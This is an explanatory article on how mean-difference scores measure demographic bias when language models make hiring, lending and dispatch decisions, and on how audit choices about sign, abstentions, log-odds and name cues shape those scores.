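# Mean-difference scores for demographic bias in decisions, and their limits in audits

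## How a mean-difference score is built from paired choices

A mean-difference score measures how much better or worse a decision-maker treats applicants from one demographic group than otherwise identical applicants from another. The idea comes from the correspondence audit, a field experiment in which researchers send employers fictitious résumés that are identical except for a name associated with a particular race or sex, and count the callbacks. Researchers now run the same experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Rozado (2026) notes in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* that several organisations already use such models to analyse résumés, and auditors have also tested them on hypothetical loans, visas, parole hearings and police dispatch.

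Researchers disagree about what a mean-difference score measures. Some read it as discrimination. Others suspect that part of it reflects how a model responds to any edit of its prompt, whether or not the edit concerns race or sex. Still others object that the average can be zero even when individual applicants get unequal treatment. All of them are interpreting the same simple calculation, and some of the disagreements depend on what the auditor subtracted from what and how the auditor handled replies in which the model declined to decide.

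### From one pair to an average

Two versions of a job application form a matched pair when they differ only in a cue to the applicant's demographic group, such as the name Latoya on one and Mary on the other. The auditor subtracts the outcome for the reference group from the outcome for the group of interest, here Black applicants.

In a paired choice, a model sees both versions together and is asked to pick one for an interview. An applicant's outcome is 1 if picked and 0 if passed over. If the model picks Latoya, the outcome for the group of interest minus the outcome for the reference group is 1 − 0 = +1. If it picks Mary, the difference is 0 − 1 = −1. If it declares a tie, the two outcomes are equal, so the difference is 0. The codes +1, −1 and 0 used in many audits are these differences.

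A single pair reveals very little, since the model had to pick somebody. The auditor therefore repeats the exercise with many applications and many names, and averages the codes. If the group of interest wins A times, the reference group wins B times and T pairs end in a tie, then

score = (A − B) / (A + B + T)

With 55 wins, 35 losses and 10 ties, the score is 20/100, or +0.20. When there are no ties, T is zero and the formula becomes A/(A + B) − B/(A + B), the share of choices that went to one group minus the share that went to the other. Those two shares add up to 1, so the score also equals twice the first share minus 1. A 50% share gives 0, a 60% share gives +0.20 and a 75% share gives +0.50. Without ties, +0.20 therefore means a 60:40 split, though it is easy to misread as a 70:30 split or as "20% of choices were biased".

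Some papers score decisions from −1 to +1, and others from 0 to 1. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) codes each decision +1 or −1. In its example, 75 decisions one way and 25 the other average to 0.5. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tests 18 models on anonymised résumés, gives 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, with an ideal average of 0.5. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) codes a decision against the marginalised group as 1 and the reverse as 0, so its unbiased average is also 0.5. Doubling an average from either of the last two papers and subtracting 1 converts it to the scale from −1 to +1. Comparing scores without this conversion is misleading, because 0.5 means balance for Bai and colleagues but a three-to-one imbalance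 for Bui and colleagues.

### A worked example: who gets the mathematics award

*Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (Baldwin, 2025, *Frontiers in Education*) applied the method to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. In each prompt, an imaginary teacher asked which of two students should get a mathematics award, and listed 20 multiple-choice questions with each student's answers and running total. One student had a first name common among Black women in American mortgage records (Latoya, Latonya, Tameka, Lakisha or Latrice) and the other a first name common among White women (Mary, Susan, Jennifer, Patricia or Linda). The prompts never mentioned race, because in early trials GPT-3.5 was less likely to choose a student when they did.

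The two students in a prompt always had the same total of 5, 10, 15 or 20 correct answers. Below 20, they had got different questions right, so their applications were not identical. Baldwin therefore used each pair of answer sheets in four prompts, which swapped the sheets between the students and also swapped the order of the names, because some models favour the student listed first. Each answer sheet appeared equally often under a Black-associated and a White-associated name. This matches the applications across prompts, so any advantage of a particular answer sheet cancels in the average. With 125 pairs of answer sheets for each total, there were 500 prompts per total and 2,000 per model.

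GPT-3.5 chose the Black student 1,061 times out of 1,596 (66.5%) and the White student 535 times (33.5%). Its score is the difference between those shares, +0.33. GPT-4 chose the Black student 291 times and the White student 276 times, for a score of +0.03.

These figures and the statistical tests exclude replies that Baldwin labelled "equivocal". The label applies when the model failed to select a student, for instance because it answered that equal totals left no fair way to decide, so it mixes declared ties with refusals. It covers 404 of GPT-3.5's 2,000 replies (20.2%) and 1,433 of GPT-4's (71.7%). The last column below counts them as 0.

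| Model and total | Black student | White student | No choice | Score, choices only | Score, no choice = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 5 correct | 311 | 175 | 14 | +0.28 | +0.27 |
| GPT-3.5, 10 correct | 264 | 161 | 75 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| GPT-3.5, 15 correct | 272 | 147 | 81 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| GPT-3.5, 20 correct | 214 | 52 | 234 | +0.61 | +0.32 |
| GPT-3.5, all | 1,061 | 535 | 404 | +0.33 | +0.26 |
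| GPT-4, 5 correct | 98 | 88 | 314 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4, 10 correct | 108 | 113 | 279 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4, 15 correct | 85 | 75 | 340 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4, 20 correct | 0 | 0 | 500 | undefined | 0 |
| GPT-4, all | 291 | 276 | 1,433 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Counting equivocal replies as 0 changes GPT-3.5's overall score little, from +0.33 to +0.26, which still clearly favours the Black student. The effect is larger when both students had perfect totals, where the answer sheets were identical and only the names differed. When only choices are counted, GPT-3.5's lean doubles from +0.30 at 15 correct answers to +0.61 at 20. With equivocal replies counted as 0, it rises only from +0.25 to +0.32. Most of the apparent jump comes from a smaller denominator, because the model declined to choose in nearly half of the prompts with perfect totals. GPT-4 declined in all 500 of those prompts,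 so its choices-only score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

The right denominator depends on what the teacher would do when the model abstains. The choices-only score measures the model's lean when it picks someone, so it suits a teacher who would keep asking until the model gave a name. Counting abstentions as 0 gives the average over all requests, which suits a teacher who would toss a coin after an abstention. Readers can compute both scores if an audit reports the three raw counts, as Baldwin's does.

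Baldwin reports a p-value of 0.557 for GPT-4's score. If the model were equally likely to choose either student, a split at least as uneven as 291 to 276 would occur by chance about 56% of the time, so the split is not evidence that the model favors either one. A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It is a range around the measured score, calculated by a method that would capture the true score in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For choices coded +1 and −1 without ties, the usual interval is the score ± 1.96 × √((1 − score²)/n), where n is the number of choices. This gives about +0.28 to +0.38 for GPT-3.5 and about −0.06 to +0.11 for GPT-4.

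So the data for GPT-4 are compatible with no lean, and also with a true score of +0.10, which is a 55:45 split. Baldwin correctly reports "no detectable bias" in the abstract, but 567 choices are too few to support the later remark that GPT-4 appears to have done the task without bias. If the equivocal replies are counted as 0, the interval shrinks to roughly −0.02 to +0.03, because the 1,433 zeros are treated as evidence of even-handedness. All of these intervals treat the prompts as independent, which is not quite true because four prompts share each pair of answer sheets. Other auditors, including Bui and colleagues, get their intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many new samples from the recorded codes, with repeats allowed, averages each sample, and keeps the middle 95% of the averages.

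### When the model judges one applicant at a time

Many audits present each applicant in a separate prompt. The model decides on Latoya's application in one conversation and Mary's in another. This may change the result, but the score is built in almost the same way. For each pair, the auditor still subtracts the reference group's outcome from the outcome for the group of interest, then averages the differences over all pairs.

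In the simplest case, each decision is yes or no. A pair scores +1 if only the group of interest gets a yes, −1 if only the reference group does, and 0 if both get the same answer. The average score equals the difference between the groups' yes-rates, so if the group of interest has a rate of 62% and the reference group 58%, the score is +0.04, or 4 percentage points. In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, Žliobaitė (2015) calls this the "mean difference", says it was the most popular measure in early work on the subject, and notes that others had called it the "discrimination score". That early work compared everyone in one group of a dataset with everyone in another, without adjusting for differences in income or experience. Matched pairs remove those differences because the two applications are otherwise the same.

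Scores from separate yes-or-no decisions tend to be smaller than scores from forced choices. When a model judges applicants separately, most matched pairs get two yeses or two noes and contribute a zero. In a forced choice, each pair contributes +1 or −1, however slight the preference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen models as résumé screeners, found statistically significant racial gaps in callbacks of between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points. The largest of these is 0.03 on the scale from −1 to +1. Baldwin's GPT-3.5 score of +0.33 is eleven times as large, but this doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 was eleven times as biased as the worst of these screeners.

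Some audits ask models for ratings instead of verdicts. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls and had them assign each a priority from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (the most urgent dispatch). Each call had two versions, and the score is the mean priority for one version minus the mean priority for the other. The score is measured in priority levels, so it may not be clear whether a gap of 0.3 levels is large.

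Cohen's d, a common standardized effect size, is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual outcomes scatter. For ratings from separate judgments, Guey and colleagues divide by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of ratings. For a single set of signed codes, the divisor is the standard deviation of the codes, as in *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another framework from the same group. With the second formula, Baldwin's choices-only results give a d of about 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.03 for GPT-4.

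With language models, d needs more care than it does with people. Auditors often turn off the randomness in a model's replies, which can leave almost no variation between runs. Suppose each version of a call is run 30 times. One version always gets priority 3, and the other gets priority 4 in every run but one, when it gets 3. The difference in means is just under one level, but d is about 7.5. If that one run had also given 4, the standard deviation would be zero and d would be undefined. A difference can therefore produce a large d by being very consistent, even if it isn't very large, so audits should report the raw difference as well.

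The last version of the score uses log-odds. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, put 9,450 yes-or-no questions to Claude 2.0, a model from the company Anthropic. The questions came from 70 templates, such as whether to approve a mortgage, which the researchers filled with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races. They did not count yeses and noes. They read off the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, divided it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and converted the result, p, to log-odds:

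log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

The score for a group is its log-odds minus the log-odds for the reference group, averaged over the questions. Tamkin and colleagues estimated it with a regression that let the effect of each characteristic vary from question to question, and found that simple subtraction and averaging gave very similar values. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses simple subtraction and averaging.

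The score uses log-odds because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If a model approves the reference group with probability 0.98, another group's probability can be at most 0.02 higher, and a question like that pulls an average of probability differences towards zero. Log-odds range from minus infinity to plus infinity, and a probability of 0.50 corresponds to log-odds of 0.

A score of +1.0 multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.72. In the example Tamkin and colleagues give, this raises a probability of 0.50 (odds of 1 to 1) to 0.73, a gain of 23 percentage points. The same score raises a probability of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) to 0.98, a gain of 3 points, and a probability of 0.05 to about 0.13, a gain of 8 points.

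For that reason, a log-odds score means little to an applicant without the starting point. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), which adapted the same 70 templates, provides an example. For English prompts that stated the applicant's background, the score for African-American applicants relative to European-American ones was 0.157 with GPT-3.5 and about twice as high, 0.327, with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The reference applicant, a 65-year-old European-American man, started at log-odds of 0.081 with GPT-3.5 and 2.022 with GPT-4o, or probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.88. From those starting points, the advantage is 3.9 percentage points with GPT-3.5 and 3.0 with GPT-4o, so the model with the higher score shows the smaller advantage in probability.

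Near the ends of the scale, the distortion is reversed, and log-odds exaggerate small changes in probability. A move from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but would change almost nobody's outcome, and a few such questions can dominate an average. The measure also requires the model's probabilities. An auditor who can only collect answers, and who gets 30 yeses out of 30, can't calculate a finite log-odds from them.

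### What the sign means

The meaning of a positive score depends on the order of subtraction, which varies between papers, so the order is the first thing to check. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a software toolkit for detecting bias, subtracts the privileged group's favourable-outcome rate from the unprivileged group's, so a positive value means that the unprivileged group does better. Žliobaitė and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) subtract in the opposite order, so a positive value means discrimination against the protected group.

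Scores with the same sign can favour different groups, as two audits already mentioned show. Baldwin's result for GPT-3.5 is +0.33, which favours Black students. The result for GPT-3.5-turbo in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* is +2.12 percentage points, which favours White applicants because the callback gap is White minus Black. The tasks differ as well, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a table that listed both with their original signs would make them appear to favour the same group.

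The meaning of a score's sign depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. Rozado had 20 models choose between a man and a woman, sometimes for a promotion or a loan and sometimes for a layoff or an eviction. Women were chosen in 56.4% of the 23,983 decisions about good outcomes, a score of +0.13, and in 48.7% of the 23,991 decisions about bad outcomes, a score of −0.03. The negative score slightly favors women, because being chosen for a layoff is a loss. Pooling the two raw scores gives about +0.05, but reversing the sign for the bad outcomes first gives about +0.08.

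Tamkin and colleagues tried to ensure that "yes" was always the good answer for the person concerned, and discarded templates that failed this test, which helped cut the number from 96 to 70. Their published list of topics still includes "Suspending an account", where a "yes" would be unfavourable unless the full question is worded in an unexpected way. Lim and colleagues also ask negatively worded versions of the questions, and count "no" as the favourable answer to those. No such correction would work for every case in the dispatch audit, because a positive difference there means a more urgent police response, which is welcome to a neighbour with bruises but unwelcome to a man whom a caller has described as a suspect.

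In a third family of scores, a positive value means that the decision fits a stereotype. Bui and colleagues assign +1 when a model sends the dialect speaker to the job that requires less education, and also when it matches the dialect speaker with the friendlier co-worker, because Germans tend to regard dialect speakers as friendly. Only the first decision harms the dialect speaker. The bias score of BBQ, a widely used set of test questions about social stereotypes, works the same way. *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar score based on harm, assigning +1 when the first of two groups gets the negative role, −1 when the second does, and 0 otherwise.

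| Source | What the number is | A positive or high value means | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | log-odds of yes, group minus 60-year-old white man | the group does better | 0 |
| *AI Fairness 360* | favourable-outcome rate, unprivileged minus privileged | the unprivileged group does better | 0 |
| Žliobaitė | favourable-outcome rate, general minus protected group | the protected group does worse | 0 |
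| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | callback rate, White minus Black | White applicants do better | 0 |
| *Small Changes, Big Impact* | win rate of a résumé with a cue against a neutral one | the résumé with the cue does better | 0.5 |
| Bai and colleagues | share of decisions against the marginalised group | the marginalised group does worse | 0.5 |
| Kumar and colleagues | average of +1, −1 and 0 | the first group gets the negative role more often | 0 |
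| Bui and colleagues | average of +1 and −1 | decisions fit the stereotype | 0 |
| Guey and colleagues (dispatch) | difference in mean priority, 1 to 5 | police respond more urgently | 0 |

The reference group also varies across the table, from a white man of 60 to a résumé with no cue, and that choice alone can change a score. Audits are easiest to compare under the convention used for Latoya and Mary, which subtracts the reference group's result from that of the group of interest and codes the outcome so that higher is always better for the applicant. A positive score then means that the group of interest did better. With Black applicants as the group of interest, the callback gap for GPT-3.5-turbo becomes −2.12 percentage points, and Baldwin's +0.33 stays the same.

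### How a score of zero can arise

The mean-difference score is zero if the model gives both versions of every application the same outcome, or if some applicants' gains from belonging to the group cancel out others' losses.

A ceiling or floor effect can also bring the score close to zero. A model that approves everyone in a test has a yes-rate of 100% for both groups, even if it might treat them differently in harder cases. In the dispatch audit, the differences largely disappeared when the content of a call settled its priority. An auditor who tested only hostage-takings and trivial enquiries could therefore have found little difference and missed the bias in more ambiguous calls.

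Abstention is a fourth way to get a score near zero, if the auditor counts ties and refusals as 0. GPT-4 scored zero for students with perfect totals because it refused to choose all 500 times. For this reason, Guey and colleagues publish the proportion of neutral replies, which includes refusals, next to each BiasLab score. A score near zero means that the model chose each side about equally often if few replies were neutral, and that it mostly took no side if many were.

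Discarding the refusals does not solve the problem, because it can also produce a score of 0 when the groups are treated differently. Suppose a model judges 100 matched pairs one applicant at a time. In the reference group, it answers yes to 50 applicants and no to 50. In the group of interest, it answers yes to 40, no to 40, and refuses to judge 20. Without the refusals, both yes-rates are 50% and the score is 0. But 50 people in one group got a yes and only 40 in the other, so if a refusal leaves an applicant with nothing, the score should be −0.10. The dispatch audit therefore reports refusals separately for each model and checks whether any model refuses more often when the demographic cue is present. Bai and colleagues found that models rejected about 20% of their decision tasks. Their main test of decision bias used about 26,500 decisions, compared with 33,600 replies in the companion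 test of word associations, which suggests that the rejected tasks were left out of the average.

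## The case for reading the score as discrimination

Researchers who read a mean-difference score as discrimination make a causal argument. In ordinary hiring data, Black and White applicants differ in many ways besides race, so a gap in outcomes has many possible explanations. In a correspondence study, the researcher assigns the names to the applications, and nothing else about an application depends on that decision. If the outcomes differ on average by more than chance would produce, the names caused the difference. The argument doesn't require a theory of why the decision-maker reacted to the names, so it applies to a language model as well as a hiring manager.

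### The method and its legal meaning

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, explained why economists needed to study discrimination with written résumés. Surveys record less about workers than employers see, so two people who look alike in a survey may look different to an employer. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of Black and White actors to real job interviews. Written résumés avoid two weaknesses of that approach: no two actors are identical, and the actors knew the purpose of the study.

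Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Each employer typically received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. One résumé in each pair, chosen at random, had a distinctively African-American name, and the other had a White name. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African-American names about 15, which is a mean difference of about 3 percentage points. A White name increased callbacks by the same amount as eight additional years of experience.

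Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise with more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and in each pair one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants.

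Kline and colleagues also connected the method to the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment in employment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. An employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race engages in disparate treatment, whether the employer dislikes Black applicants or uses race to guess how productive they will be. A correspondence study measures how far decisions depend on perceived race, so its result comes close to measuring disparate treatment.

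The score may still fall short of legal proof. Kline and colleagues consider it unclear whether audit statistics alone could win a disparate-treatment case, though the statistics could help a regulator choose which companies to investigate. Audits of language models are even further from legal proof, because they usually test a model outside any employer's hiring process. Even so, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

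### Seventy kinds of decision

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues applied the method to a wide range of language-model decisions. They wanted to find problems before companies used models for such decisions, so they tested hypothetical ones. A language model proposed the topics and wrote the templates. Human raters gave a sample of the finished questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality. In one question, a firm asks whether to offer a job to a 30-year-old white female accountant with excellent references but little experience.

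The regression that the researchers fitted to Claude 2.0's 9,450 answers is a mixed-effects model:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here y lists the log-odds for each question. The fixed effects, β, are the average effects of age, gender and race over all 70 templates. The random effects, u, describe how each template departs from those averages. For example, Claude might approve refunds more readily than parole, or respond more strongly to race in one than in the other. X and Z record the applicant and template for each answer, and ε is the remaining error.

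The reference profile was a 60-year-old white man, and the researchers called each group's estimated effect relative to him its "discrimination score". They chose the age of 60 for statistical convenience. Plain subtraction gives nearly the same scores because the questions covered every combination of characteristics, so each race appeared equally often with each age, gender and template.

When the prompts stated the applicant's identity, the scores were positive for women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and negative for people over 60. The score for Black applicants relative to white ones was positive in almost all templates, so the result did not depend on a few unusual ones. A second set of prompts kept the age but replaced the words for race and gender with a name, such as Jalen Washington. With these prompts, the positive scores were much smaller, and the score for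 Black applicants was no longer statistically significant. Rewording the prompts did not change the signs of the scores, and instructions not to discriminate removed most of the differences.

The direction for race was the opposite of what field experiments had found among employers. Tamkin and colleagues suggested this might be because the people who rated Claude's answers during training had different preferences from the median American voter, or because training meant to prevent racist and sexist answers had generalised too far. They called the result positive discrimination but took no position on whether developers should remove it, because that depends on disputed questions about affirmative action.

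Claude 2.0 is now an old model, and other researchers have since re-analysed the benchmark to check whether edits unrelated to demographics also change a model's answers. The original design was also limited because it used one-paragraph descriptions instead of full applications. Its regression had no terms for combinations of characteristics, so it could not show whether Claude treated Black women differently from Black men.

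### Larger audits of hiring

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues studied real job applications in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). In an earlier version of the paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), they report obtaining the applications, which were for teaching posts in a large Texas school district, through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. GPT-3.5 gave its top rating to a larger share of women than men, and to a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than White applicants. These gaps were imprecisely estimated, and even precise estimates would not have established bias, because the higher-rated groups might have been better qualified.

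The researchers therefore created eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, picked at random without regard to race or gender. Each model recommended whether to hire the applicant, on a scale from 1 to 5. To check that the models had noticed the cues, the researchers separately asked them to identify each applicant's race and gender. The answers generally matched the intended groups, although some weaker models often failed to give a usable answer.

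The eleven models in the published audit rated women slightly higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than White ones. In the paper's supplement, Gaebler and colleagues convert these gaps into hiring rates. The rates differ by a few percentage points, and differ most when the employer hires only applicants with the top rating. The researchers hypothesise that the gaps come from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training on text.

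A correspondence study can also work without matched pairs. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 361,000 fictitious résumés by drawing work experience, education, skills and names at random. A résumé with a Black woman's name and one with a White man's name could therefore differ in every other respect. Over tens of thousands of résumés, though, strong and weak careers spread evenly across the groups, so any difference in average scores must come from the names or from chance. Differences between careers still add noise that matched pairs would remove, so An and colleagues used a very large sample and a regression that adjusted for the contents of each résumé.

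Five models scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers' VoxDev article *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five gave women higher scores than men, and that most gave Black men lower scores than White men. In a 2024 preprint, An and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.379 points higher than White men, White women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower.

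For GPT-3.5, Black applicants scored on average only 0.074 points below White applicants. Black women scored 0.156 points above White women, which partly offset the 0.303-point disadvantage of Black men relative to White men. An auditor who reported race and gender separately would have concluded that GPT-3.5 favoured women and was nearly neutral on race.

An average gap of 0.3 points out of 100 can affect who is accepted. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the gap is equivalent to about 6 in every 100 Black men dropping by one five-point step, which can take an applicant below a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar White men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. Across the five models, An and colleagues estimate such differences at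 roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

### Older and newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan followed the field experiment by Kline and colleagues as closely as they could, with models in place of employers. They made four Black-White pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the first and last name. Each of 14 models received one profile at a time and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to offer a phone interview. The gender comparison used 48,048 pairs and 13 of the models.

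The table shows seven of the models, with the signs reversed from the paper so that positive numbers favour Black applicants or women. The callback rate is from the race comparison.

| Model | Release | Callback rate | Black minus White (points) | Women minus men (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | −2.12 | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | +0.35 (not significant) | +5.80 |
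| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | +0.61 | +1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | +3.01 | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | +1.04 | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | +0.14 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | +1.60 | +0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White applicants and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black applicants and four showed no significant racial gap. Two of the nine gaps, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender comparison favoured women.

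Gao, Jiang and Yan conclude that hiring bias reversed direction between 2023 and 2024 models, probably because of changes in post-training, and that neither direction meets the requirement of equal treatment. They have strong evidence that most of the newer models favour Black applicants and women on this task, but weaker evidence for a reversal, because only one model in their panel dates from 2023. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured women and Black applicants when the prompt stated their identity.

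Results for GPT-3.5 itself vary between studies. It favoured men in this audit and women in the one by An and colleagues, although both concerned résumés for entry-level jobs. It favoured White applicants here but Black students in Baldwin's test of mathematics awards. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the task appears to matter as well as the date of release. Gaebler and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a model separately for each use.

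Some systems from 2024 also leaned the other way. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can rank résumés by similarity to a job description. The models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024). A recruiter who searches résumés with such a model could therefore introduce the opposite bias from one who asks a chatbot to judge each résumé.

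*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* describes GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found within employers. But the overall gap in their field experiment was 2.1 points, practically the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12. The employers contacted 24% of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%. GPT-3.5-turbo therefore rejected about 8% of White applicants and 10% of Black applicants, so a Black applicant's risk of rejection was about a quarter higher.

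A score is also specific to the outcome the auditor measured. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave older models identical résumés with men's and women's names. The models generally rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but most of them offered women lower pay. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. Someone who saw only the hiring scores would conclude that the models favoured women. The causal argument still holds, because each score can correctly estimate the cue's effect on one outcome, but an auditor can't describe a model as simply biased for or against a group.

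### What else a name signals

Random assignment proves that the name caused the gap, but names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. A name's familiarity may also matter. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and an unusual name tends to take more of them than a common one, which can itself change the results. The gap might therefore measure class, if the model marks down Lakisha because the name suggests a poorer family, or familiarity, if it does so because the name is rare in the training data.

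Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated the point about class. For each first name, they looked up the average education of mothers who had given it to their babies, and they found little relationship between that average and the name's callback rate. They also assigned addresses at random. An address in a wealthier neighbourhood helped applicants with Black names no more than those with White names, though it should have helped them more if employers had been marking down Black names because they suggested poverty.

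That evidence concerns employers in two American cities more than twenty years ago, and a language model may have learned different associations. Models do react to status in some settings. *Prestige over merit* (2025) tested models as peer reviewers of academic papers and found that they gave women at less prestigious institutions lower quality scores than comparable men, but gave women at more prestigious institutions higher scores than comparable men.

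Gaebler and colleagues have a partial answer for models. They used twenty names for each combination of race and gender, and repeated their analysis with a separate effect for every name. The individual names made little difference and the gaps between groups stayed about the same, so a few peculiar names cannot explain the result. But the analysis can't rule out an association shared by all the names in a group. If a model associated all twenty Black women's names with lower income, the names' individual effects would be similar, and the influence of income would remain part of the estimated effect of race.

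Prompts that state the applicant's identity avoid this problem, because words such as "Black" and "female" are common and don't reflect the parents' taste in names. If the gaps came only from the class or rarity of names, they should disappear when the prompt states the identity. In Tamkin and colleagues' audit, the scores for race were larger with stated identity than with names. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, in which models chose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions, reports a similar result for gender. The models preferred candidates with women's names, and the preference grew when a line stating the candidate's gender was added. A model could still infer something about income from the word "Black", but an employer who makes that inference is using race to judge the applicant, which is already disparate treatment under the law. Stating identity does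 make the prompts less realistic, since few résumés mention the applicant's race.

Most of the newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* favour Black names. The direction of this gap also counts against the usual objection, which is that Black names suggest lower status and the decision-maker penalises low status. If these models also penalised low status, the penalty would be hiding part of an even larger preference for Black applicants. The objection could explain these results only if the models favoured applicants they took to be disadvantaged, which is possible but which none of these audits tested.

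Adding more cues to a résumé can make the difficulty worse. Keita and colleagues gave five models twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, and the models' average salary estimates were between 1% and 3% higher for men's versions than for women's. But besides differing in name, title and pronouns, the versions described women with words such as "understanding" and men with words such as "technical". The researchers also tested 300 résumés with the same description for both. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap. An auditor who attributed the whole gap to the applicant's gender would have overstated the effect of gender.

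If class or familiarity explained part of a gap between names, the applicant would still lose the interview, but the legal claim would be closer to disparate impact, in which a rule that doesn't refer to race puts one racial group at a disadvantage. An auditor can test for this by comparing common with rare names, or names from richer and poorer families, within the same racial group. If replacing one White name with another changed the answers as much as replacing it with a Black name, race would not explain the gap well. The small effects of individual names in Gaebler and colleagues' audit suggest that this did not happen with ratings of teachers. But their names were all chosen to signal race strongly, so the rarer and more ambiguous names that many applicants have remain untested.

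## The case that the score partly measures sensitivity to any edit

Replacing one White name with another is a control edit, a change that should not affect the decision. Auditors need control edits because language models often change their answers after a trivial rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that one model changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone isn't evidence of strong sensitivity to gender. They argue that an auditor can't attribute a change to a demographic cue without comparing it with the change from a control edit of the same size.

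### The attribute and its wording

The argument comes from causal inference, the study of cause and effect. A treatment has a single, well-defined effect only if every way of giving it leads to the same result, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. Demographic edits may not meet this condition. An auditor can change a patient's gender by replacing "male" with "female", changing the pronouns or changing the first name. The main edit in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes the gender word and the first name together. All these edits also change how common the words are, how many tokens they take up and how the rest of the sentence reads. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment because it changes the attribute and its wording together.

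The choice of wording can even reverse a result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares several cues that signal the same group, including dialect, across three tasks and three models. For each task and model, the researchers noted which group most of the cues favoured. An audit that used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

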